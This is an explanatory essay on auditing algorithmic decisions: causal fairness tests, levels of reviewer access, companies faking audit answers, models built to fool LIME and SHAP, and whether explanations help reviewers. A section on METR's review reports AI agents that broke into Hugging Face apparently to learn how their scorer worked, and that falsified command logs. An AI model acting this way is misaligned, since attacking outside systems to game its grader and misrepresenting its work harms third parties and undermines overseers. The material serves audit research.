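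The objection also applies to judging whether two people are "similarly situated". Suppose a résumé lists a degree from Howard, a historically Black university. A tester who changes the applicant's race could leave the degree alone, replace it with one from an equally selective university, or remove it. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the same point about counterfactual fairness, which requires first choosing which imagined worlds to compare and what makes one closer to the actual world than another. If that choice depends on a view of what race is and which differences ought to matter, the test assumes part of the moral answer it was supposed to supply.

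Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. A tester who randomises the name on an application changes one aspect of race, the employer's perception of it, without having to change the applicant.

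This reply succeeds for tests of a model. A tester can replace the name without changing the rest of the file, and can observe the decision before and after. If a refusal becomes an approval, the name made the difference, whatever race ultimately is. The objection still applies to how the test is designed and interpreted. Calling the result racial discrimination requires social knowledge of what the name signals, and whether to change the university as well as the name depends on what the tester counts as part of race. A sensible audit reports both versions. It should also check for files that become odd after the change, since a model may react to a mismatch between the name and the rest of the résumé.

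The reply does much less to support counterfactual fairness and indirect effects. An analyst who changes what a lender sees today cannot learn what credit history a woman would have built over twenty years as a member of another group. For that, race itself would have to change, or a long series of past perceptions and treatments. An analyst who treats race as shorthand for many interventions must still list them, and different lists will give different credit histories.

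The decomposition can still be used if its result is interpreted more modestly. The formula for the indirect effect compares minority applicants' actual credit histories with those of majority applicants of the same age. A reviewer can read the lender's 8 points as the change in approvals if minority applicants had the majority's credit histories and the lender treated them as it treats the majority. This interpretation involves changes to credit histories and lending rules, which people can make, and does not require imagining a change of race. It is still a causal claim and depends on the absence of hidden common causes. It also doesn't establish that an individual claimant was denied a loan because of her race, which is usually what she wants to prove. The best evidence for that comes from rerunning the model on her own file with the signal changed, but this test covers only what the model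 did with the signal.

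## Records, access and commitments that a review depends on

A reviewer can rerun a lender's model on a claimant's file only if the lender has kept both and allows the reviewer to use them. The company under review usually holds almost all the evidence, and each kind of causal claim requires a different part of that evidence.

| Claim | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Different inputs would have changed the score | The inputs as the model received them, the exact model version, and a way to run it |
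| A different score would have changed the flag | The threshold that day, and any rules the company applied after the score |
| The flag changed a person's decision | What the person saw and did, and when, plus similar cases decided without the flag |
| The decision changed the outcome | Outcomes for flagged and unflagged cases, and how cases came to be in each group |
| A particular internal signal produced the score | The model's weights, or an interface for editing its activations |
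| The abnormality began at a particular variable | Upstream records for this case and a history of normal ones |

A review must use the original input values, because recomputing them later can change them. The traveller's record showed a change of address because she had moved recently. If the bank recalculates that input from its customer database a year later, it will get 0 instead of 1, which lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.80. The review must also account for rules applied after the score. If the bank exempts customers who tell it about a trip in advance, a replay of the model alone will predict freezes that never happened.

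Some evidence disappears within seconds. For example, a language model may answer from a text that software has just assembled from instructions, customer history and retrieved documents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, note that systems rarely save this text, and advise investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first. The AI Act's rule against altering a system before an investigation does not help recover text that was never saved.

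### Four levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and activations, and lets the auditor retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and uses the system, such as training data, source code and internal test results.

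Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an imaginary incident to show how access affects what a reviewer can conclude. An AI assistant at a financial advisory firm steers clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the logs, the prompts and the documents the assistant consulted, so it can look for a planted document, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's developer can check whether someone tampered with the training data. A regulator who can see only inputs and outputs has to run experiments, often on a substitute model, and can support only a much weaker conclusion.

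Companies resist giving deeper access because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run internal tests through an interface without receiving the weights, or work in a secure room at the company's offices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that in practice, outside auditors of the most advanced models often get only black-box access, and only at the developer's discretion.

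### What queries alone can establish

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at minimum be able to query the model. Models with the same training data or architecture can behave differently, so examining either doesn't show how the finished system treats anyone. A query tests the system itself, and one query may be enough to answer a but-for question about a single score.

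Queries are much weaker evidence that a fault is absent than that it is present. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. An auditor with query access can look for cases in which it does, but cannot try every conversation. With access to the activations, the auditor can check whether anything in them distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If nothing does, that is stronger evidence that the model will not favour either group, although methods for reading activations are still imperfect. Query access also doesn't let an auditor separate the model's behaviour from the effects of any filters around it, or establish what the developers intended. Cen and Alur note that intent is often relevant to guilt in US law.

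All this assumes that the answers are genuine. A company that recognises an auditor's queries can answer them differently from its customers' cases, although Cen and Alur wrote that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how easily an auditor could notice. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's output for a different input, and trained detectors to spot the substitution. Detectors given only the yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they had. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, adding the raw score improved detection by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input 0.05.

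Goyal and colleagues found a different pattern when the auditor was measuring the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had enough computing power to use them, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the auditor needs only the outputs, provided they are genuine. The study used artificial classifiers with five inputs, and Goyal and colleagues caution that better detection methods may exist.

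A company may need to change very few answers. Suppose an auditor sends 200 queries for each of two groups. Each changed answer moves one group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so two changes can hide a 1-point gap, as *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates. Hiding a 10-point gap would take 20 changes. An auditor can look for altered answers by sending some of the same queries through an ordinary customer account. If each recheck of an altered answer is certain to expose it, the paper's formula for the chance of catching at least one is

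```
1 − (1 − m/n)^k
```

where m is the number of altered answers, n the number of queries and k the number of random rechecks. With 100 rechecks, the auditor has a 99 per cent chance of catching the company that altered 20 answers, but only a 39 per cent chance of catching the one that altered two.

Other defences make the audit harder to recognise or the answers harder to fake. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a platform can manipulate its answers more easily if it sees all the queries before answering any, and proposes that auditors use their prior knowledge of the cases to judge whether the answers are honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) mentions hiding the audit queries among many others and requiring a cryptographic proof of fairness. It also considers a company that works through a dishonest auditor, a threat that defences against the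 company alone do not address. For a reviewer of past decisions, the simplest check is to compare the company's answers with letters that real customers received.

### Replaying a model whose answers vary

The bank's formula gives the same score every time, but many language models generate text partly at random, so the same loan file may lead to a refusal on one run and an approval on the next. The reviewer therefore estimates the effect of an edit by running the recorded file unchanged many times, then running the edited file as many times, and comparing the refusal rates.

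Suppose a model refuses an applicant whose file lacks a payslip. In 100 reruns on the same file it refuses her 70 times, and in 100 reruns with the payslip added it refuses her 40 times. The payslip lowers the chance of refusal by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. If the random choices in the two versions are independent, there is a 60 per cent chance that the payslip would have prevented the original refusal. Without that assumption, Tian and Pearl's bounds for the probability of necessity put the chance between 43 and 86 per cent. More reruns would shrink the margin of error but would not remove this range. If the lender had saved the random numbers used for the original answer, and the software could reproduce that answer exactly, one rerun with the payslip and the same random numbers would show whether the payslip would have prevented the refusal.

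Providers also update hosted models without telling their customers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list this as one reason replays fail, and say that investigators still lack a good way to verify which version they are querying. If the unchanged file now leads to a refusal in only 5 of 100 runs, the original refusal may have been an unlikely result, or the model may have changed. A reviewer cannot tell which by querying the model again, so a lender that uses a hosted model should insist on a fixed version and record the version number with each decision.

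### Choosing a favourable explanation

A company can mislead a reviewer by choosing how to summarise the answers, even if it changes none of them. For the traveller, the foreign login's share of her score ranged from 0.08 to 0.37 across the four kinds of Shapley value calculated earlier. A bank with an embarrassing rule about foreign logins could publish the lowest figure in an explanation whose numbers were all correct.

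*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to build a model to deceive these two popular explanation methods. SHAP can test a model on records of people who could not exist. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of a record, which can be just as unrealistic. The paper's classifiers discriminate when a record looks real and use a harmless rule when it looks artificial, so the real decisions are biased but the explanation describes the harmless rule. One demonstration used the COMPAS data on reoffending.

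*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a company can find an explanation that suits it even without designing its model around a particular explanation method. When the company's interests conflict with those of the person disputing its decision, it wants an explanation that nobody can contest, and it has room to choose one because no single explanation is the true one. The argument is convincing for importance scores, because the reviewer has no fact to check them against. It is weaker for counterfactual statements, which a rerun can prove false, although the company still chooses which ones to make.

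Later work has tried to repair the explanation methods, as *SHLIME* (2025) does for SHAP and LIME, and has extended the problem from faked explanations to the faked answers described above. A reviewer can already do a lot by choosing the method before seeing any results, and by testing real files, each with one realistic change, instead of many artificial files. Access to the source code would also help, because the code must contain the switch between the two rules.

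### Publishing the causal graph before deployment

A company has the same freedom when it defends a gap between groups. It can wait for a complaint and then draw a causal graph in which the whole gap runs through education or credit history. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes a three-part scheme that would remove this freedom by making the company commit to a graph before any complaint.

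Before deployment, the company publishes a numbered version of its graph and labels each arrow as permitted or forbidden. An auditor then calculates the Causal Harm Rate, the share of people whose decision would change if their protected characteristic changed and the effect travelled only along forbidden paths:

```
CHR = (1/N) × Σ_i  1[ Ŷ_i(a′, forbidden paths) ≠ Ŷ_i(a, forbidden paths) ]
```

N is the number of people, a and a′ are the two values of the characteristic, and Ŷ_i is the model's decision for person i. The term in square brackets is 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they don't. Variables on permitted paths keep their observed values. The calculation uses abduction, action and prediction. Kareem and Çeliktaş treat a rate above 0.05 as a breach.

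Finally, the company signs a record of each decision, which contains the inputs, the prediction, the contribution of each path, a counterfactual explanation, the model's identity, the policy version and a digest of the graph. A digest is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The system combines the digests of many records into one signed code and links it to the previous one, so an auditor can detect whether someone later altered a record. The records hold most of the information needed for a replay, but they omit what a human reviewer did with the prediction, which Audita's signed messages would cover.

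Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the scheme on 10,000 synthetic loan applicants, whose overall characteristics they matched to published totals from the Palestine Monetary Authority. They created four scenarios and trained a model on each.

| Scenario | Causal Harm Rate | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.012 | 32.1% | 25.5% |
| Gender acts only through permitted variables | 0.000 | 32.1% | 25.5% |
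| Direct discrimination against women | 0.430 | 45.0% | 16.3% |
| Discrimination through age as a proxy | 0.386 | 30.6% | 20.9% |

The rate stays near zero in the second scenario, where approval rates differ by 6.6 points, but that gap does not show whether the reasons for it are permitted. However, the first two scenarios have identical approval rates because their published equations are the same. Gender lowers the credit score in both, and neither adds a further penalty. Comparing these two scenarios therefore shows the effect of labelling the arrows, but does not test whether the rate can distinguish two different lenders.

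Two other figures are hard to reconcile with the equations. The age penalty applies to applicants over 55, but gender does not affect age, so the penalty creates no path from gender to the decision and cannot explain the rate of 0.386. In the third scenario, the permitted differences already favour men, so a penalty that only hurts women should change at most 28.7 per cent of decisions, which is the gap in approval rates. A rate of 0.430 would mean that the trained model also favours some women. The table is better read as an illustration of the idea than as a measurement of how well it works.

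Kareem and Çeliktaş also used 1,000 records from the German Credit dataset, a standard benchmark. They assumed a forbidden direct arrow from sex to the decision and found a rate of 0.204, compared with a gap in approval rates of 0.087. Nobody has yet reported using the scheme at a working lender, and Kareem and Çeliktaş list its reliance on synthetic data as one of its limitations.

### One missing arrow

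Kareem and Çeliktaş's most important result comes from testing the graph. When they left out the arrow from gender to the decision in the scenario with direct discrimination, the rate fell from 0.430 to 0.012, well below the limit of 0.05, even though the lending had not changed. The approval rates were still 45.0 per cent for men and 16.3 per cent for women. Adding a false arrow to the correct graph only raised the rate to 0.445.

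The Causal Harm Rate falls almost by definition when the arrow is left out, because it counts only effects that travel along forbidden arrows, and without that arrow the graph has no forbidden route from gender to the decision. A lender that wants to pass the audit therefore has a reason to omit the arrow, even though this error does the most damage. Signatures do not help, because they would prove only that the lender applied the same defective graph to every decision.

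A reviewer can find the missing arrow from gender to the decision in two ways. If gender is among the model's inputs, the reviewer can change it alone, as in the tests with swapped names, which will reveal a direct effect whatever the published graph looks like. The reviewer can also check past decisions. A graph without the arrow implies that men and women who are alike on every other direct cause have the same chance of approval, so if the records show a difference, the graph is wrong somewhere.

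If the lender from the discrimination example published a graph with no arrow from ethnicity to the decision, the graph would fail the second test. The result would not show whether the missing cause was favouritism or unrecorded savings, but the lender would have to name that cause and defend it.

A lender could also keep the arrow and label it "permitted", which would lower the rate just as effectively. This choice is easier to challenge because anyone who reads the graph can see the label.

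### Who draws the graph and who can challenge it

In the study, two domain experts independently proposed the direct causes of the lending decision and labelled the arrows. Where they disagreed, Kareem and Çeliktaş consulted supervisory guidance and Plečko and Bareinboim's work on causal fairness. The experts' agreement scores were 0.81 for which arrows exist and 0.74 for which are permitted, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This agreement makes carelessness less likely, but the experts could still have missed the same things, and no applicant or opposing party took part.

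Different people should make the two kinds of choice. Whether credit history affects a decision is a factual question, and the company's staff are well placed to propose an answer as long as outsiders can test it. A regulator or court should decide whether credit history is an acceptable reason, because that is a legal and moral question. Customers and advocacy groups should be able to propose extra arrows for the causal diagram before deployment, and the company should have to calculate the rate with and without each disputed arrow. If the rate stays under the limit in every version, the dispute does not change the result. If the rate exceeds the limit in some versions, the reviewer knows which arrows to investigate.

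Refutation tests can expose some errors. In a placebo test, the analyst replaces each person's gender with a coin toss and recalculates the effect, which should vanish if the method is sound. But a lender that omitted the arrow from its causal diagram would pass, because its measured effect is already close to zero. The test guards against finding discrimination where there is none, while claimants usually worry that real discrimination will be missed.

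Sensitivity ranges account for possible hidden common causes. Kareem and Çeliktaş added an invented hidden factor at four strengths to the scenario with direct discrimination and recalculated the rate each time. Even at the greatest strength, the lower end of the confidence interval was about 0.21, so the finding of a breach held. For the German records, the lower end never fell below 0.172. These ranges help guard against a lender blaming an unrecorded factor. But a range calculated from a graph without the forbidden arrow could be narrow, close to zero and still wrong, so the company should report ranges for the competing graphs as well as its own.

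### METR's review of the Hugging Face incident

A recent outside review shows how much a reviewer can learn from good records when they cannot run experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

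OpenAI gave the reviewers more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The reviewers also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and received free use of a model to help with the analysis. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI set the dates the review covered and could remove non-public information from the report.

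The records were incomplete and partly false. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and estimated that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had made the log show a false result for at least one command. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. A signed log would not have prevented the false results, because the agents changed what the system recorded in the first place.

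METR was fairly confident that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, but it was more cautious about why. The agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had solved their tasks, and METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how this scorer worked. In part of the analysis, a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled their reasons. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When asked for each agent's main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

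METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and warned that the two motives were often hard to separate. The labelling model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misrepresented some of what it read. The labels also describe the reasons that the agents wrote down, which can leave out a cause. A but-for test would have required giving some agents a full description of the scorer and observing whether they still joined. METR could not run this test on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

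The review did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. For now, outsiders can carry out reviews of this kind only if a company invites them. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledged that some of its judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report were affected by the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

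## Whether explanations help reviewers judge decisions better

Even a reviewer with full access to a model will usually read some explanation of its output, such as a list of important inputs or a heatmap. Suppose the bank tells its analyst that the foreign login added 0.40 to the traveller's score. She may then understand the model better, meaning she can predict its output for another customer. She may also trust the model more, spot an error such as a login record that belongs to somebody else, or make the right decision about the freeze. Studies often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another, but an explanation that improves one can worsen another.

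### Clinicians with a biased model

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) describes a randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, they were right about 73 per cent of the time. They then saw a model's ratings, and a random half also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. Some ratings came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

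| Model | Change in accuracy, ratings only | Change in accuracy, ratings and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not prevent the biased models from reducing clinicians' accuracy. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, cites the 9.1-point figure to argue that explanations can make people worse at detecting errors. This trial doesn't support that stronger claim, because accuracy fell slightly less with the heatmaps than without them, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

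Some of the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician had to know that it showed what the model used, not where the disease was. She then had to recognise low bone density as a sign of age and conclude that the model was predicting pneumonia from age. Jabbour attributes the failure to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

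Other medical studies have also found that explanations add little to the advice itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and it may partly reflect another look at the scan, because the heatmap came last. The review rated only eight studies, about 16 per cent of its total, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 118 people who were not medical experts preferred counterfactual explanations to two attribution methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. That study provides little evidence on whether counterfactual explanations would help doctors make better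 diagnoses.

In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), the model was right in 80 per cent of cases. People who saw its advice did better than people who did not, but no better than the model alone. Explanations did not markedly improve their performance.

### When agreement looks like accuracy

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result. But that study included only cases where the advice was correct, so anything that made participants agree with the advice would have raised their accuracy.

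For yes-or-no decisions, let p be the share of cases in which the model is right. Let a be the rise in agreement that an explanation produces when the model is right, and b the rise when it is wrong. Then

```
change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b
```

Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the model whether it is right or wrong, so it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad. Accuracy rises by 10 points if the model is always right and by 6 points if it is right 80 per cent of the time. Reviewers, however, mostly see decisions that somebody has disputed. If the model is right in only 40 per cent of those, the same explanation lowers accuracy by 2 points. An explanation that improves accuracy in everyday use may therefore reduce it in appeals.

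### Errors in credit decisions

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, measured several of the four outcomes in one experiment. Most of them worked for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, though the conclusions are their own. They asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for credit and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision in each of five cases. Two decisions were correct. The other three were refusals in which the algorithm used a false entry, relied on a single factor, or ignored an income of £280,000.

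Participants received one of four explanations at random. The first listed all the available data, including inputs the algorithm had ignored, and compared the applicant with past applicants. The second listed only the factors the algorithm had used, with the importance and direction of each. The third combined features of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives the result for the first explanation, then how far each of the others differed from it in percentage points.

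| Participants who | Data list | Factors used | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| challenged the refusal based on a false entry | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| challenged the reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| challenged the failure to consider income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| named the most important factor | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

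People who learned how the algorithm worked were better at naming its most important factor and felt more confident, but they missed more of the errors in its logic. A general drop in suspicion doesn't explain this, since all the groups judged the two correct decisions about equally well. Those who learned the rule were also worse at identifying the algorithm's role in the decision. Only about 34 per cent of those who saw both the data list and the rule chose the right description, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw only the data list.

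Every group received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much the data list helped and how much the other explanations did harm. The list had an advantage in the last case because it showed the ignored income next to the average for past applicants. Comparing explanations with and without the decision rule is cleaner because nothing else changed. With the rule, 59 per cent of participants challenged the reliance on one factor, compared with 71 per cent without it, and 31 per cent challenged the failure to consider income, compared with 36 per cent.

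Belton and colleagues suggest that when people see a rule, they check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule is sound. They also suggest that a false entry is easier to find when there is less to read. They did not design the experiment to test either idea, and they counted a decision as "correct" whenever it matched their own model's prediction of missed payments. Still, the first idea describes a familiar danger in auditing. A reviewer can read that the bank freezes accounts at 0.60 and confirm that the traveller scored 0.85 without asking whether a holiday should count as evidence of fraud.

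### "Because" and "if"

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, tested whether the wording of an explanation matters. Lay participants studied 16 decisions, made either by an app that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or by an invented app for chemical safety. Some read causal explanations, such as "because she drank few units of alcohol", and others read counterfactual ones, such as "if she had drunk more units". "Causal" here refers only to the word "because", and neither kind of explanation came from a causal model.

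In the first experiment, 177 people rated the counterfactuals as more helpful, but the two groups predicted the app's decisions on new cases equally well. Participants' knowledge of the subject mattered more. They correctly predicted 66 per cent of the decisions about drivers and 56 per cent of those about chemicals. Guessing would have got 50 per cent right.

In the second experiment, 173 people decided for themselves whether to drive or to handle a chemical. Those who had read counterfactuals made slightly better decisions overall. Counterfactuals improved accuracy by roughly 15 percentage points when the right answer was "safe" or "under the limit", but "because" explanations did better by roughly 8 points in the other cases. Celar and Byrne think people may pay most attention to an explanation that mentions the bad outcome. If that holds for flags, "the bank froze the account because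 of a foreign login" may guide a decision better than "without the foreign login, the account would have stayed open", although the second is easier to verify by a replay.

In two further experiments, with 184 and 186 people, the apps and their explanations were wrong in every case. Participants' later answers matched the faulty app in 42 or 43 per cent of cases about drivers and 52 or 53 per cent of those about chemicals. The wording of the explanations made no difference. Participants knew something about alcohol, so they had reason to reject the app's false explanations about drivers, but an equally false statement about a chemical could seem plausible. Celar and Byrne acknowledge, however, that an app that is always wrong is an extreme test. Users have much less reason to doubt a model that is wrong one time in twenty.

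### Why a sound explanation can mislead

An explanation can be accurate and still persuade people to accept a wrong answer. In an experiment on reading chest X-rays, *Fool Me Once?* (2024) separately varied the correctness of the advice and of its explanations, which were written, heatmaps or both. Explanations improved performance when they were as good as the advice. Poor explanations did harm when the advice was right, and correct explanations led people to agree with wrong advice. For example, a text may correctly describe a cloudy patch on a lung but support the wrong diagnosis. Fluent explanations from language models make this more of a concern, yet *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that research has concentrated on whether a model's diagnosis is correct and neglected how its explanations influence doctors.

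Attributions carry a different risk, which is that a reviewer may treat the model's output as independent evidence for its own score. An analyst who reads that a foreign login added 0.40 to the score, for example, may conclude that foreign logins cause fraud and count the explanation as further evidence against the customer. But the 0.40 only describes the bank's formula, and the score already includes it.

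Lack of time makes both mistakes more likely. An analyst with thirty seconds per case has time to read three factors but not to check them against the file.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* provides some evidence in the other direction. People reading radiology reports sometimes moved from a wrong answer to the right one after seeing the explanation for a wrong prediction. The proposed reason is that the explanation led them to reflect on their own answer. An explanation is most likely to help in this way when a bad reason is easy to recognize, as it was for the drivers.

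### What carries over to professional reviewers

Most of these participants were clinicians or lay people recruited online, and neither group closely resembles auditors. Lay participants have little to lose from a mistake and cannot request more documents. They also know less about lending than a supervisor, so they may miss faults that a supervisor would catch. Jabbour's participants, however, were professionals working in their own field, and they still followed biased advice, so knowing the subject may not be enough without knowing how models go wrong.

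Research on financial reviewers has mostly asked what they want from explanations. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) reports interviews at three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. These institutions disagreed about how extensive explanations should be. At one bank, money-laundering investigators received the most important features behind each flag. At another, analysts checked flags against many sources outside the model, which participants in the credit experiment could not do. *AI is Entering Regulated Territory*, a study of supervisors and financial-crime models, notes that researchers have rarely examined supervisors' perspective.

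The trials with judges and social workers described earlier varied whether officials saw a score, but not how the score was explained. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges seemed better at picking out what mattered in information the algorithm did not use, such as aggravating circumstances. If so, an explanation of the algorithm would not have given the weaker judges that skill.

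### Remedies that researchers have tried

One approach is to warn people about bias when they make the decision. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people without expertise decided whether to grant parole in invented cases. They worked alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. With the charts, their decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they worked alone. However, the recommendations were already balanced between groups, and adding the charts improved fairness only marginally. The bias figures came from a random number generator, so they could not have helped anyone find a real fault in a model. Any benefit probably came from reminding people to think about bias.

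Showing how confident a model is may affect trust more than other explanations do. Daish and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and others on predicting incomes, in which explanations other than a confidence score had no significant effect on trust and could make joint decisions less accurate. A confidence score can still mislead reviewers if the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, as a biased model may.

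Explanations seem to work best when people can check them against something else. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) cites a survey by Fok and Weld, who found that people working with an AI that explains itself rarely outperform both people alone and the AI alone, unless the explanation helps them verify the answer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes clinicians who assess infants' risk of cerebral palsy from video. They valued a graph of the predicted risk for each five seconds of film, which they could compare with what they saw, rather than the technical explanations the developers had expected them to want. This example doesn't show whether their assessments improved.

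Another approach, called evaluative AI, sets out the evidence for and against each possible answer instead of defending one recommendation. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment that compares this approach with conventional explanations for people reporting illegal online content. The experiment includes deliberate AI errors and records whether people then choose an unnecessarily severe response.

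A regulator or bank could run a similar test on its own reviewers by planting known errors in old files. The test should count mistaken challenges as well as successful ones. Suppose reviewers examine 20 faulty decisions and 20 sound ones. Without explanations, they challenge 12 faulty decisions and 4 sound ones. With explanations, they challenge 15 faulty decisions and 7 sound ones. They judge 28 of the 40 decisions correctly either way, because the explanations only made them more likely to challenge decisions, whether faulty or sound.

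Tests of explanations also need a control. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one for advice on insulin doses. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons so that they no longer matched the patient, without telling the doctors. If reviewers do as well with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the content of the explanations isn't helping them.

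A similar test with customers should report results separately for different groups. Popoola and Sheppard point out that no existing measure of fair explanations assesses whether all groups can understand the explanations and act on them. An explanation that helps most applicants find an error in their file may be useless to those who struggle to read the language it is written in.
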